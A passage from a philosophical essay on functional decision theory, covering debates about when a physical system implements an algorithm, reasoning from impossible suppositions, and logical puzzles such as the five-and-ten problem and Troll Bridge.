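Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that it is far too easy for a physical system to count as running a program. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B, while a rock lying in the sun goes through four distinct physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4, in four minutes. If "A" stands for "r1 or r3" and "B" stands for "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, and so it runs the program. The same method works for any program of this kind that takes no input, so every ordinary object would run all of them. John Searle similarly argued that some pattern of moving molecules in the wall behind him must match the structure of the word processor WordStar.

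This would be a serious problem for FDT. If every rock runs Fiona's function, she has to suppose that every rock would have been different if her function had returned something else. Or perhaps the rocks would have been the same and only the labels would have changed. Putnam's method can't determine which, because he chose the labels to fit what the rock actually did.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that, as well as passing through the right sequence of states, a system must be one that would still have followed the program if it had been in a different state or received a different input. The rock fails this test, since nothing makes a rock in some fifth state move to A or B on schedule. But Chalmers found that a rock with a clock and a dial attached could still pass the test for simple programs without inputs, so he also required the parts of a computation's state to correspond to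 separate parts of the physical system. A wall almost certainly lacks the organisation needed to run WordStar.

That seems a good answer to Putnam, but it has two consequences for FDT. Chalmers's conditions concern what a system would physically do in other circumstances, so anyone who uses them to draw logical arrows must first know a good deal about the causal arrows. He also accepts that a complicated system implements many computations at once, so although his account implies that a rock doesn't run every algorithm, it doesn't identify a single algorithm for each system.

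Searle thought a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall but would leave the deeper problem unsolved. He held that nothing in physics makes a mark a symbol, so a system computes only relative to someone who interprets it.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) raises a worry like Searle's against FDT. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, ours displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer, which is a different algorithm from ours. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further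 fact about which algorithm the foreign machine is "really" running.

He applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent. Whether the simulation ran her algorithm depends on how we interpret its outputs, and we could interpret them in various ways. So under FDT she should take one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

The example supports his claim about sameness better than his claim about the verdict. Suppose the simulation prints "2" when the agent's function returns "one box" and "1" when it returns "two boxes", and the predictor, who knows this, fills box B when she sees a "2". Whether or not we call the simulation's algorithm the same as the agent's, if the agent's function had returned "two boxes", the printout would have been "1" and box B would be empty. What matters to the agent depends on how the predictor uses the printout. A reply below MacAskill's essay made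 the same point with a simulation that gives its answers in French.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to MacAskill and other critics, makes this more exact. Let *f* and *g* be two functions, and let φ be a reversible relabelling of the inputs and outputs of *f* as inputs and outputs of *g*. The functions are isomorphic if, for every input *x*,

*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*)).

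For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of the outputs. The relabelling may cover only part of what each system does. For example, two thermostats can switch the heating on under the same conditions even if they share no circuitry.

But relabelling also lets us match a decision in one situation with any coin, since the decision has one input and two possible outputs. If the agent takes one box and a coin on Neptune lands heads, we pair "one box" with heads and "two boxes" with tails, and the equation holds for everything that happened. We want to say that the coin wouldn't have landed tails if she had decided differently. What actually happened doesn't settle that counterfactual claim, just as it doesn't settle whether the cellular automaton's rule is a table or a formula.

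MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to look for an account of when a physical system implements an algorithm, and he warns that most such accounts find too many algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as Fiona's decision process, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice of boxes. *Pragmatic FDT* responds by having the agent act only on isomorphisms that she has good reason to believe in and can exploit, and nobody has proposed one between a brain and the economy. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that MacAskill was wrong about the facts. The post doesn't try to show that, since it deliberately gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same.

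The post instead proposes a procedure in which the agent first works out what CDT recommends and the value of following it. She then looks for likely isomorphisms between her own decision process and other parts of the world. For each one, she finds the best policy and weights its value by the probability that the isomorphism holds. She adopts that policy if its weighted value is higher than the value of following CDT. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

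As stated, the comparison can go wrong in the simplest case. Suppose the agent is certain that the predictor simulated her exactly, and is 99.95% confident that box B is full because she expects to take one box. By the causal calculation, taking both boxes is worth 0.9995 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,000,500. One-boxing under the isomorphism is worth only $1,000,000, so she sees no gain from exploiting the isomorphism and takes both boxes. The remedy is presumably to value the baseline, taking both boxes, on the assumption that the simulation does the same, which makes it worth $1,000.

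Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, replied that he is happy for FDT to need facts about which computations a system runs, because he thinks we need such facts anyway. For instance, anyone who thinks that an organism suffers because of the computations in its brain already assumes that these facts exist. This won't persuade people who reject that view of the mind, as Searle did. FDT might also need different facts from those that determine suffering, since whether something suffers could depend on how it computes, while a predictor needs only the right answer.

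### From an exact simulation to a visible trait

Most predictors are less convenient than a perfect copy, and it helps to go through some of them in order.

An exact simulation is easy to classify. It runs the agent's function on the agent's input, so FDT recommends taking one box. Death probably runs Fiona's algorithm too. If he calculates the movements of her atoms step by step, his calculation has parts that correspond to the parts of her brain and change as they do, so it meets Chalmers's conditions even if Death knows nothing about algorithms.

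If an agent can tell whether she is in a simulation, her function receives different inputs in the simulation and in reality. *Pragmatic FDT* points out that her best policy is then to take one box if simulated and both if real.

Suppose the predictor has only a coarse model of the agent, which captures how she thinks about money and boxes and nothing else. The model computes a different function from hers, though the two may agree on this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor holds an accurate representation of the agent's function rather than literally implementing it, and that errors in the representation weaken the dependence without eliminating it.

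We can put a number on "weaken". Let *d* be the probability that the forecast would match whichever output the function gave. Otherwise the forecast is the same whatever she does, and box B is full with probability *b*. Then:

- One box: *d* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *d*) × *b* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: (1 − *d*) × *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better if *d* is more than 0.001, so even a very poor model of the agent is enough, just as a very poor replica was enough in Lewis's argument. *Pragmatic FDT* says that an agent facing a shrewd person with good instincts should usually take both boxes, because instincts are limited. With the usual prizes, that reason seems too weak. Two-boxing would be better only if the person's instincts were nearly useless, or responded to something other than the agent's decision, such as a nervous manner.

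A third predictor reads the agent's source code and proves that it returns "one box" without running it, just as anyone can see that 6288 × 1048 is even without multiplying it out. She computes a function from programs to theorems, which isn't the agent's function even after relabelling, so the definition that requires two systems to compute the same function doesn't cover her. But if her proofs are reliable, she couldn't have proved "one box" about a program that returns "two boxes". A follower of FDT would surely want to take one box here.

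A related difficulty arises for programs that read one another's code. As *Pragmatic FDT* recounts, Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how such programs could cooperate when their code is identical, but a trivial difference in the code could end the cooperation. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues later designed programs that cooperate based on proofs about each other, so their code doesn't have to match.

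Another predictor relies only on a record of 100 games she has watched the agent play, and predicts one-boxing if the agent took one box in more than half of them. MacAskill lists knowledge of someone's past behaviour among the methods that involve nothing like running that person's algorithm. Although this predictor only counts past choices, the agent's function produced them. If the function receives the same input every time, then supposing that it returns "two boxes" today means supposing that it did so in every earlier game, and the record would be different. In that case, FDT recommends one box.

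But if the agent's input includes the record so far, her function receives a different input in each game, so we can no longer infer from today's output what the earlier ones would have been. In a long series of games, she could take one box slightly more than half the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average approaching $1,000,500. In the last game she should take both, because no later forecast will use the result. So how finely we divide her inputs determines whether her past choices depend on her present output, even though the predictor does the same thing in either case.

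If the records are about other people, the answer depends on why they chose as they did. Some may have reasoned exactly as she does, but most probably didn't.

At the opposite extreme from a simulator, a predictor might use only one visible trait. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. Because she isn't computing the agent's function, FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it did for the blue-eyed agent. MacAskill objects that most real predictors would be more like this one than like a simulation. Many people who favour one-boxing never thought it mattered how the predictor made the prediction, so a theory that recommends one-boxing only for simulators has lost much of its original appeal.

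Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing here, and several commenters thought it plainly correct. An Englishwoman doesn't change her nationality by leaving the $1,000 behind. EDT doesn't help MacAskill much either. If she knows her nationality and knows that the predictor uses nothing else, her choice gives her no more evidence about box B, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The two theories recommend different choices only if she doesn't know which trait she has.

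Even here the dependence may not be zero. Demski imagines that a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and that it shaped how they decide in such cases. If one of them had decided differently, the others might have too, and the statistics for Scots would have shifted slightly, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast.

### Whether the verdict jumps

MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation can change when nothing important has changed. Suppose a physical condition, such as the lesion, causes both a tendency to one-box and money to be in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. But suppose the condition works through a person, who looks for it and puts the money in if she sees that it will make the agent one-box. FDT's defenders would presumably say that she is a predictor and that the agent should take one box. MacAskill sees no reason why it should matter that the causal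 chain runs through a person. He also imagines making the condition gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation.

FDT's defenders can deny that adding a person makes a difference. If her rule is to give the money to anyone with the condition, she would follow it whatever the agent's function returned, so the agent should still take both boxes. The case would be different if she studied the condition and worked out from it how the agent would reason. But as MacAskill says, many cases fall in between, such as a person who half understands the rule she follows.

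Demski and others answered that a sudden change of recommendation is normal. If the price of one of two hotels rises a penny at a time, at some point the other becomes the better choice. In the coarse model, the advantage of one-boxing is *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which likewise rises smoothly with *d* and passes through zero at *d* = 0.001. Near that point, an agent who picks the wrong option loses almost nothing.

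The reply works only if *d* changes smoothly. If computing a function is all or nothing, connecting one more transistor might make *d* jump from 0 to 0.99, and the advantage would then jump from −$1,000 to $989,000. The hotel example has no such jump. So the reply needs a sense in which a system can compute the agent's function to a degree.

One could treat *d* as the agent's uncertainty about whether the predictor is running her function. This works if she hasn't seen the predictor's notes. But MacAskill can stipulate that she has a complete physical description of the predictor, and if he is right about implementation, she then has nothing left to be uncertain about.

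A better test is how often the forecast would match the agent's choice if she ran a different program. An experimenter could estimate this by giving many agents different programs, showing each agent to the predictor, and counting the matches. Small changes to the predictor would usually produce small changes in the count. This seems to me the best answer to the objection about sudden jumps, but someone still has to decide which programs to include, and a predictor who does well with slightly altered programs may do badly with very different ones.

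### Attempts at a sharper definition

*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* (Casper, 2020) proposes a definition close to that kind of experiment. A forecast subjunctively depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would hold whatever source code someone chose for the agent. If someone could choose any program for a blue-eyed agent, her eye colour would stop predicting her actions, but a simulator's forecast would still match them. The definition also covers the predictor who uses proofs, since that predictor would read whichever program the agent had.

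The definition gives odd results in other cases. If someone chooses the agent's program just before the last of her 101 games, her record stays the same, so by this definition a forecast based on the record doesn't depend on her at all. The definition also seems to miss the clearest case of a dependence that isn't physical, which is that of the twins, two agents who arrived at the same algorithm independently. Choosing a new program for one twin leaves the other running the old one, so the correlation between them disappears.

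A commenter who defends theories like FDT objected to the focus on source code in Casper's post. On the commenter's view, an agent's algorithm is fixed, and she chooses only what it returns. If someone rewards only agents whose code picks the first option in alphabetical order, an agent with that code would get the reward, but an agent with a different algorithm couldn't get it whatever she chose.

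The same commenter gave an example that is also hard to reconcile with the original definition. Someone offers the agent $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that she would raise her hand now, and $1,000 if she keeps it still. The commenter thinks she should raise it, which would settle a fact about the past without changing anything. The earlier state only has to entail what she does, so nothing in the past needs to have computed her function. If entailment is enough for dependence, a past state can depend on her function without having implemented it.

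Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, reads the original definition more loosely, as covering any two decision processes that involve the same calculation. He adds that this can come about causally, as when one person solves an equation and tells another the answer. This reading includes the scribe in Paris, but also many other cases, because involving the same calculation is a weak condition.

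Some critics think all these definitions are wrong to start with the function because, as with grounding, a system's physical behaviour determines its function. Code written to square numbers is an exception, since the programmer chooses the function first and it guides the construction. The exception doesn't cover human brains, which nobody built to match a chosen function.

Whether an agent's behaviour determines which function her brain computes affects the verdict in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she takes one box. If behaviour determines the function, then had she taken both boxes, her brain would have been computing a different function. The predictor, who ran the original function, would still have forecast one box, and she would have gained $1,000 more. To get the answer that functional decision theory (FDT) gives, we have to keep the function the same and suppose that its output is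 different, so that the prediction changes too.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid the metaphysical dispute. They say that they speak of a shared function only to simplify the exposition, and that one could instead say that the decision-makers depend on each other. Dropping the function removes the arrow that the critics dislike, but it also removes what was supposed to determine which decision-makers depend on each other.

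### Finding oneself in a physical description of the world

Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Naturalized induction* that CDT and EDT face a version of this problem, as FDT does, because an agent who is part of the physical world has to work out where in that world she is.

Suppose an agent has five complete physical descriptions of how the world might be, perhaps as cellular automata, and finds them equally likely. She then makes an observation. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains agents but none who makes that observation. She can rule out those three and give each of the remaining two a probability of one half. But the descriptions mention only cells or atoms, so to do this she needs a rule for identifying which arrangements of them amount to her making that observation.

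Oesterheld shows with two examples that decisions can depend on the rule for identifying instances of the agent. In the first, two similar agents with the same goals each have a button. Pressing agent 1's button produces 1 unit of value, while pressing agent 2's destroys 50. The person deciding knows that agent 1 is an instance of her. If agent 2 also counts as an instance of her, and she thinks she is equally likely to be either one, then under CDT she values pressing at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5 and doesn't press. If agent 2 is merely similar to her, she knows that she is agent 1 and presses. Under EDT, she doesn't press in either case, as long as the two agents' choices are strongly correlated.

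The second example puts the two agents in different possible worlds, only one of which is real. As before, pressing gains 1 in the first world and loses 50 in the second. If the agent in the second world counts as her, that world may be the real one, and followers of both theories refrain. If not, she can infer from her own existence that the first world is real, so followers of both theories press.

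Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the first example if the predictor uses a simulation. A follower of CDT who thinks she may be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because the simulated choice determines what goes into box B. If she thinks the odds of this are even and cares about what the real player receives, one-boxing has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 and an expected cost of 0.5 × $1,000. So whether the simulation counts as an instance of her can change even CDT's recommendation.

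The difficulty therefore arises for all three theories, but more often for FDT. A follower of CDT or EDT can usually skip the question, because she knows well enough that she is the person standing in front of the boxes. A follower of FDT faces it whenever there is a predictor.

Oesterheld suspects that claims about which algorithm a physical process implements are neither true nor false, because there seems to be no way to test them. He considers the definition that a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output, but this can't distinguish between two sorting methods that always give the same results by different steps. That is a serious objection if the aim is to find systems with the agent's experiences, but less so if it is only to find what varies with her decisions.

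In Oesterheld's own proposal, the agent imagines that every possible world also contains a non-physical copy of herself, so she doesn't have to look for herself among the physical systems. She pretends to be that copy and uses EDT to choose, based on how the copy's choices correlate with events in the world. In the first button example she does not press, because the copy's pressing would correlate with both agents' pressing. She does not press in the second either, even if the other world obviously contains no instance of her, because she never treats her own existence as evidence about which world is real. Oesterheld admits that this is often counterintuitive.

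CDT can't use the imaginary copy unchanged, because the copy has no physical effects and CDT would therefore rate every option equally. Oesterheld notes that one could redefine causation so that the copy "logically causes" what its physical instances do, but then one would have to specify which physical systems are its instances.

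## Reasoning from the false supposition that an algorithm returned something else

Even if an agent had a complete list of the physical systems that run her algorithm, she would have to work out what would have happened if the algorithm had returned something else in order to follow FDT. But a fixed function has only one output for a given input.

FDT therefore works only if some counterpossibles are true and others false. Its followers take one box because they think box B would probably have been empty if their function had returned "two boxes". They also have to deny that box B would probably have been full in that case.

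### How one impossibility leads to everything

In classical logic, anyone who accepts a contradiction can derive any statement from it. Suppose we have proved that the agent's function returns "one box", and we now suppose that it returns "two boxes":

1. The function returns "two boxes". (This is the supposition.)
2. The function does not return "two boxes". (We proved that it returns "one box", and it has only one output.)
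3. Either the function returns "two boxes" or box B contains a million dollars. (This follows from step 1, because an "either–or" statement is true if one of its parts is.)
4. Box B contains a million dollars. (Step 2 rules out the other part of step 3.)

The same steps would also show that box B is empty, or that it contains a giraffe. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

Lewis's account of counterfactuals has a similar result. It makes every counterpossible trivially true, because an impossible supposition holds in no possible world and so there can be no counterexample. Each of the agent's options would then have made her rich and would also have left her with nothing, so she can't rank them.

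Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Daniel Nolan's best-known example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. If Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. That seems true, and the claim that they would have cared seems false. To allow for this difference, Nolan and others add *impossible worlds* to the possible ones. An impossible world needn't contain everything that follows from what is true in it, so Hobbes can square the circle there without every other statement being true. Timothy Williamson, who defends the trivial view, thinks we judge such cases by a rule of thumb. Once we accept that C would have been true, we reject the claim that something incompatible with C would have been true. He thinks this rule works well for possible suppositions but misleads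 us about impossible ones.

Even if Williamson is wrong, impossible worlds don't give FDT the particular answers it needs. Suppose the predictor runs a program that always returns the same answer as the agent's but is written differently. In one impossible world, the agent's function and the predictor's program both return "two boxes". In another, the agent's function returns "two boxes" while the predictor's program still returns "one box". The first world changes more outputs than the second, but the second breaks the mathematical equivalence between the programs. Someone has to decide which world is more similar to ours, which is the same as deciding whether to draw an arrow in FDT's graph.

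### Schwarz's three worries

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published parts of his report. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he complains that their paper says very little about how to revise one's probabilities on an impossible supposition, and he gives three reasons why this matters.

Schwarz starts with how mathematicians use impossible suppositions. Suppose there were a largest prime. Multiplying all the primes together and adding 1 would then lead us to a prime larger than the largest one. Mathematicians conclude from this contradiction that there is no largest prime. In general, whenever they can derive B from A, they accept that B would be true if A were, even if B is absurd. If FDT's suppositions work like this, the theory fails, because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz notes that if FDT had recommended two-boxing,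 box B would have been empty, and it would also have contained a million dollars and a round square.

A proof by contradiction may be a special case, since its purpose is to follow the supposition until it leads to a contradiction. In the cicada case, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley stopped before the change to arithmetic spread everywhere. But they had to choose where to stop, and FDT has no rule for making that choice.

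Even if we find such a rule, Schwarz doubts that the agent's revised degrees of belief would still be probabilities. Say she supposes that 6288 + 1048 = 7337 and gives this probability 1. Presumably she is still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because she can hardly plan anything if she isn't sure whether 0 = 1. The axioms entail that the sum is not 7337, and a statement can't be less probable than something that entails it, so this must have probability 1 too. But the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and these add up to 2. The agent can avoid this only by being certain of the axioms but not of what follows from them, which breaks the rules of classical probability.

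This threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT as well as CDT. The theorem shows roughly that an agent whose preferences and judgements of likelihood meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Their reason is that the theorem leaves open how the agent should imagine the results of her options. Schwarz replies that it requires the agent's beliefs to remain coherent under each supposition. He adds that FDT also breaks another of its conditions, because supposing that FDT recommends an act can make it likely that the agent *doesn't* perform it. If a blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay, then supposing that FDT recommends refusing makes it likely that she sends no threat and the agent has nothing to refuse.

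A defender of FDT could try to answer both points by treating the variables in the graph as unanalysed. Setting one variable then gives ordinary probabilities for the others, since the graph leaves out the axioms that forbid the new value. She could also say that the agent's options are outputs rather than acts, so that each option is certain on its own supposition. This seems to make the arithmetic work, but the theorem would then describe an agent who ignores how the variables in her graph are logically related, which is a strange foundation for a theory whose purpose is to respect logical relations.

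Schwarz's remaining worry is that the supposition is not about a particular place or time. We have a fair idea of how to suppose that a particular glass fell at noon, but FDT requires us to suppose that a function returns a certain output wherever and whenever anything computes it. He thinks we have no good account of how to suppose anything so general, even when what we suppose is possible. For example, if we suppose that FDT gave a different output for one problem, it is unclear whether we should hold its outputs for other problems fixed.

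FDT's recommendation can depend on which other outputs are supposed to change too. For example, an agent might face Newcomb's problem twice, with $1,000 in box A the first time and $3,000,000 the second, against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. On the second occasion, even a follower of FDT should take both boxes, since two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $3,000,000 + 0.01 × $4,000,000 = $3,010,000 and one-boxing is worth only $990,000. If she holds that output fixed, one-boxing on the first occasion gives her an expected total of $4,000,000, against $3,021,000 for two-boxing. If she instead thinks the two outputs would change together, because the same general reasoning produces both, she compares $1,980,000 for one-boxing twice with $3,021,000 for two-boxing twice, and takes both boxes each time. She then loses an expected $979,000 on the first occasion because two-boxing is better on the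 second.

Nobody would defend that choice, and FDT's formula avoids it by giving each input its own variable. But this doesn't determine whether one variable has an arrow to the other, or whether both depend on another fact about how the function works. We had the same problem with the twelve cells, where the effect of changing an output depended on whether we wrote the rule as a table or as a formula.

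Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible, when the agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box. But changing the supposition changes the theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose to defend the impossible supposition.

### What mathematicians can do with unproved claims

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical", and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may be impossible. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. Nobody has proved or disproved it, and either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. But mathematicians can still discuss what follows if it is false. Besides, the agent needs to answer only a narrow kind of question, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output.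 People already have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and to take this into account.

This shows that someone can reason from an impossible supposition if she doesn't know it is impossible. An agent who is still deliberating can be in that position, because either output is possible as far as she knows. But Fiona, who follows FDT, can foresee that she will take one box. When she considers taking both, she is nearly certain that her supposition is false, so the example of a mathematician who has just seen a proof of the twin prime conjecture no longer helps her much.

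Mathematicians also ask what follows from a supposition without trying to hold anything else fixed. For example, if the twin prime conjecture is false, then so is every conjecture that implies it. An agent who reasons this way about her own output will infer whatever must be true for her to give that output, including facts that she doesn't control. Defenders of FDT criticize EDT for this kind of reasoning in the smoking lesion problem.

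When people notice that someone can predict them, they can usually rely on a physical explanation, such as that the predictor has studied them or knows them well. Such explanations may be enough for everyday life, but they don't tell us how to extend this skill to cases without them, which are the cases where a distinctively logical dependence would matter.

### Choosing between $5 and $10

Some researchers tried to avoid using a special kind of supposition by having the agent rely on logical implication alone. They studied programs that choose by searching for proofs, usually in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since programs can be encoded as numbers, PA can prove facts about what they return. Such an agent looks for proofs of statements like "if this program returns 'one box', the payoff is $1,000,000".

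An attractive feature of this approach, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, is that nobody has to tell the agent which parts of the world run its algorithm. If the world contains a copy of the algorithm, perhaps in another programming language, identifying the copy and working out what it does is part of the proof. So if the approach worked, it would also solve the problem of drawing the logical graph.

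It runs into trouble with a choice that no predictor has anything to do with. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and gets whatever it takes. The agent knows its own program and the program that determines its payoff. In the version described in *Embedded Agency* (2019), it searches for a proof of some statement of the form

"If the agent takes the 5, it gets *x*; and if the agent takes the 10, it gets *y*."

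If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect the agent to take the 10, since 5 isn't greater than 10.

Let P be the statement "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5; and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0." Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5 and gets 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and logicians count "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false. So if the agent can find a proof of P, P is true.

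The argument so far assumes that there is a proof, and Löb's theorem shows that there is one. According to the theorem, whenever PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P", it can also prove P. We can formalize the reasoning in the last paragraph in PA, since it involves only what the agent's program does after finding a proof. PA therefore proves P, and the agent, if it searches long enough, finds the proof and takes the $5.

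Löb's theorem has a short proof. The theorem assumes that PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P", which logicians know how to construct in arithmetic. If PA proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, and the two together would give a proof of P. By the assumption, P would then be true. So if PA proves L, then P. This is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L, and P follows.

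Every statement in this argument is true. The agent doesn't take the 10, so "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true in the logician's sense. The agent's mistake is to base its choice on that kind of truth. *Embedded Agency* calls such a conditional a spurious counterfactual. The agent can never discover its error by experience, because it never takes the 10.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the use of Löb's theorem. "The agent proves P" could mean that P is provable in the agent's theory or that the agent's own search finds a proof, and the argument seems to switch between the two. The distinction matters because the usual theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, while a real search has to stop somewhere. But Andrew Critch has proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which applies when the limit is large enough. So the objection only works for agents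 whose search limit is too small for Critch's version to apply.

Löb's theorem can also lead to good outcomes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make them both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and they do cooperate. Like the proof about the $10, this proof makes its own conclusion true, but the result is better.

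### Repairs and what they cost

One could edit the program that determines the payoff, replacing the agent's choice with "10", and then run it. The result is 10, and no proof about the agent's real choice can affect it. But this changes the choice only where we replace it. If the world also contains a twin that runs an equivalent program under another name, the edit leaves the twin's choice unchanged, so the agent defects. The edit is a physical intervention on code, whereas proof search was supposed to also capture the logical link between the agent's choice and the twin's.

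Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that searches in a better order, starting with the best possible outcome and checking, for each act, whether PA proves that the act leads to that outcome. It takes the first act that has such a proof, and moves on to the next-best outcome only if no act has one. A spurious proof can't mislead this agent in the same way, because if it took an act because PA had proved that the agent wouldn't take it, PA would have proved something false.

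The procedure requires the agent to determine that no proof exists before it moves on, which no ordinary program can always do. It also needs proofs of exactly what will happen, so it is of little use when outcomes are uncertain. And it works only for the agent's own choices. Suppose someone uses it to find the best act for a program that always returns "Low", when "High", "Med" and "Low" have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never returns "Med", so it also proves that if the program returns "Med", the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks "Med" before "High", it recommends "Med". Soares and Fallenstein ask what it means for such a program to choose "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

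Another repair, called the chicken rule, makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Suppose PA proved that the agent would get $0 if it took the $10. PA can also prove that the agent would get $10 if it took the $10, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, the agent never finds the spurious proof, and it takes the $10 for the right reason.

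A little uncertainty may not be enough to solve the problem, although people often suggest it would be, since no real agent is certain what it will do. *Embedded Agency* gives two reasons for doubt. First, an agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. Second, uncertainty ensures that the agent has some opinion about the act it won't take, but not that the opinion is reasonable.

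Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which uncertainty leaves the agent with an unreasonable opinion. Someone must take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. If she is nearly sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would almost always mean that a ray had hit her. Under EDT, the $100 is then worth about −$900 to her, so she takes the $1, as she expected.

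An agent could also believe whichever consequence has the shortest proof. We might expect "if I take the 10, I get 10" to have a short proof, while a spurious conclusion needs a long one that reasons about the agent's own code. But *Embedded Agency* observes that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, while genuine proofs do. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs a problem in which the idea fails. Demski later presented a version of that problem as a story about a troll.

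### Troll Bridge

In Demski's Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and not crossing is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, which is worth −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, crossing counts as being for a bad reason if and only if PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each act leads to and takes the act with the best payoff it can prove.

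Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves Q, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's program makes it cross only if it has proved something better about crossing, so PA must also prove that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. PA can also check that the agent crosses. It therefore proves that the payoff is −10 and that it is some other number, so PA is inconsistent.
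4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Q.

The agent finds the proof of Q, sees that staying put is worth 0, and doesn't cross.

We should expect this agent to stay put. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and Gödel showed that PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives this by showing that a theory able to prove its own consistency could also prove a sentence that no consistent theory of this kind can prove. So a cautious agent that acts only on proofs could never have shown that crossing was safe. But its reason for staying looks wrong. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, and is certain that the bridge would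 explode.

In a second version, the agent's choice is wrong as well as its reason. This agent assigns probabilities, with probability 0 for anything it can refute. Under its chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. Otherwise it takes whichever act has the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It then expects crossing to be worse than staying, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays.

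The size of the loss makes no difference. If the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile for anyone who thought the chance of a safe crossing was better than about one in ten million. The agent still refuses because it is certain of the explosion.

Some people think the agent is reasoning sensibly, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would require proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski concedes that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but compares it to a chess player who rejects an unusual move because she would have to be mad to make it and a mad player would go on to lose. She should first work out what the move would do if she were sane, and only then judge whether making it would be mad.

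The comparison seems right for chess, but in Troll Bridge the payoff does depend on the agent's soundness. The smoking lesion problem may be a closer match. Its agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion, much as the Troll Bridge agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of something wrong with its logic. Both agents add "I do this" to what they know and ask what else must be true.

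Without something like the chicken rule, such an agent can reason its way into taking $5 over $10, but Troll Bridge shows that the rule can lead the agent to refuse to cross a safe bridge. Demski has suggested that the agent could treat conditional probabilities as basic, instead of calculating them from the probabilities of single statements, so that it would no longer have to accept the argument's conclusion about crossing. It is still unclear where sensible conditional probabilities for such cases would come from.

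### What gives a logical arrow its direction

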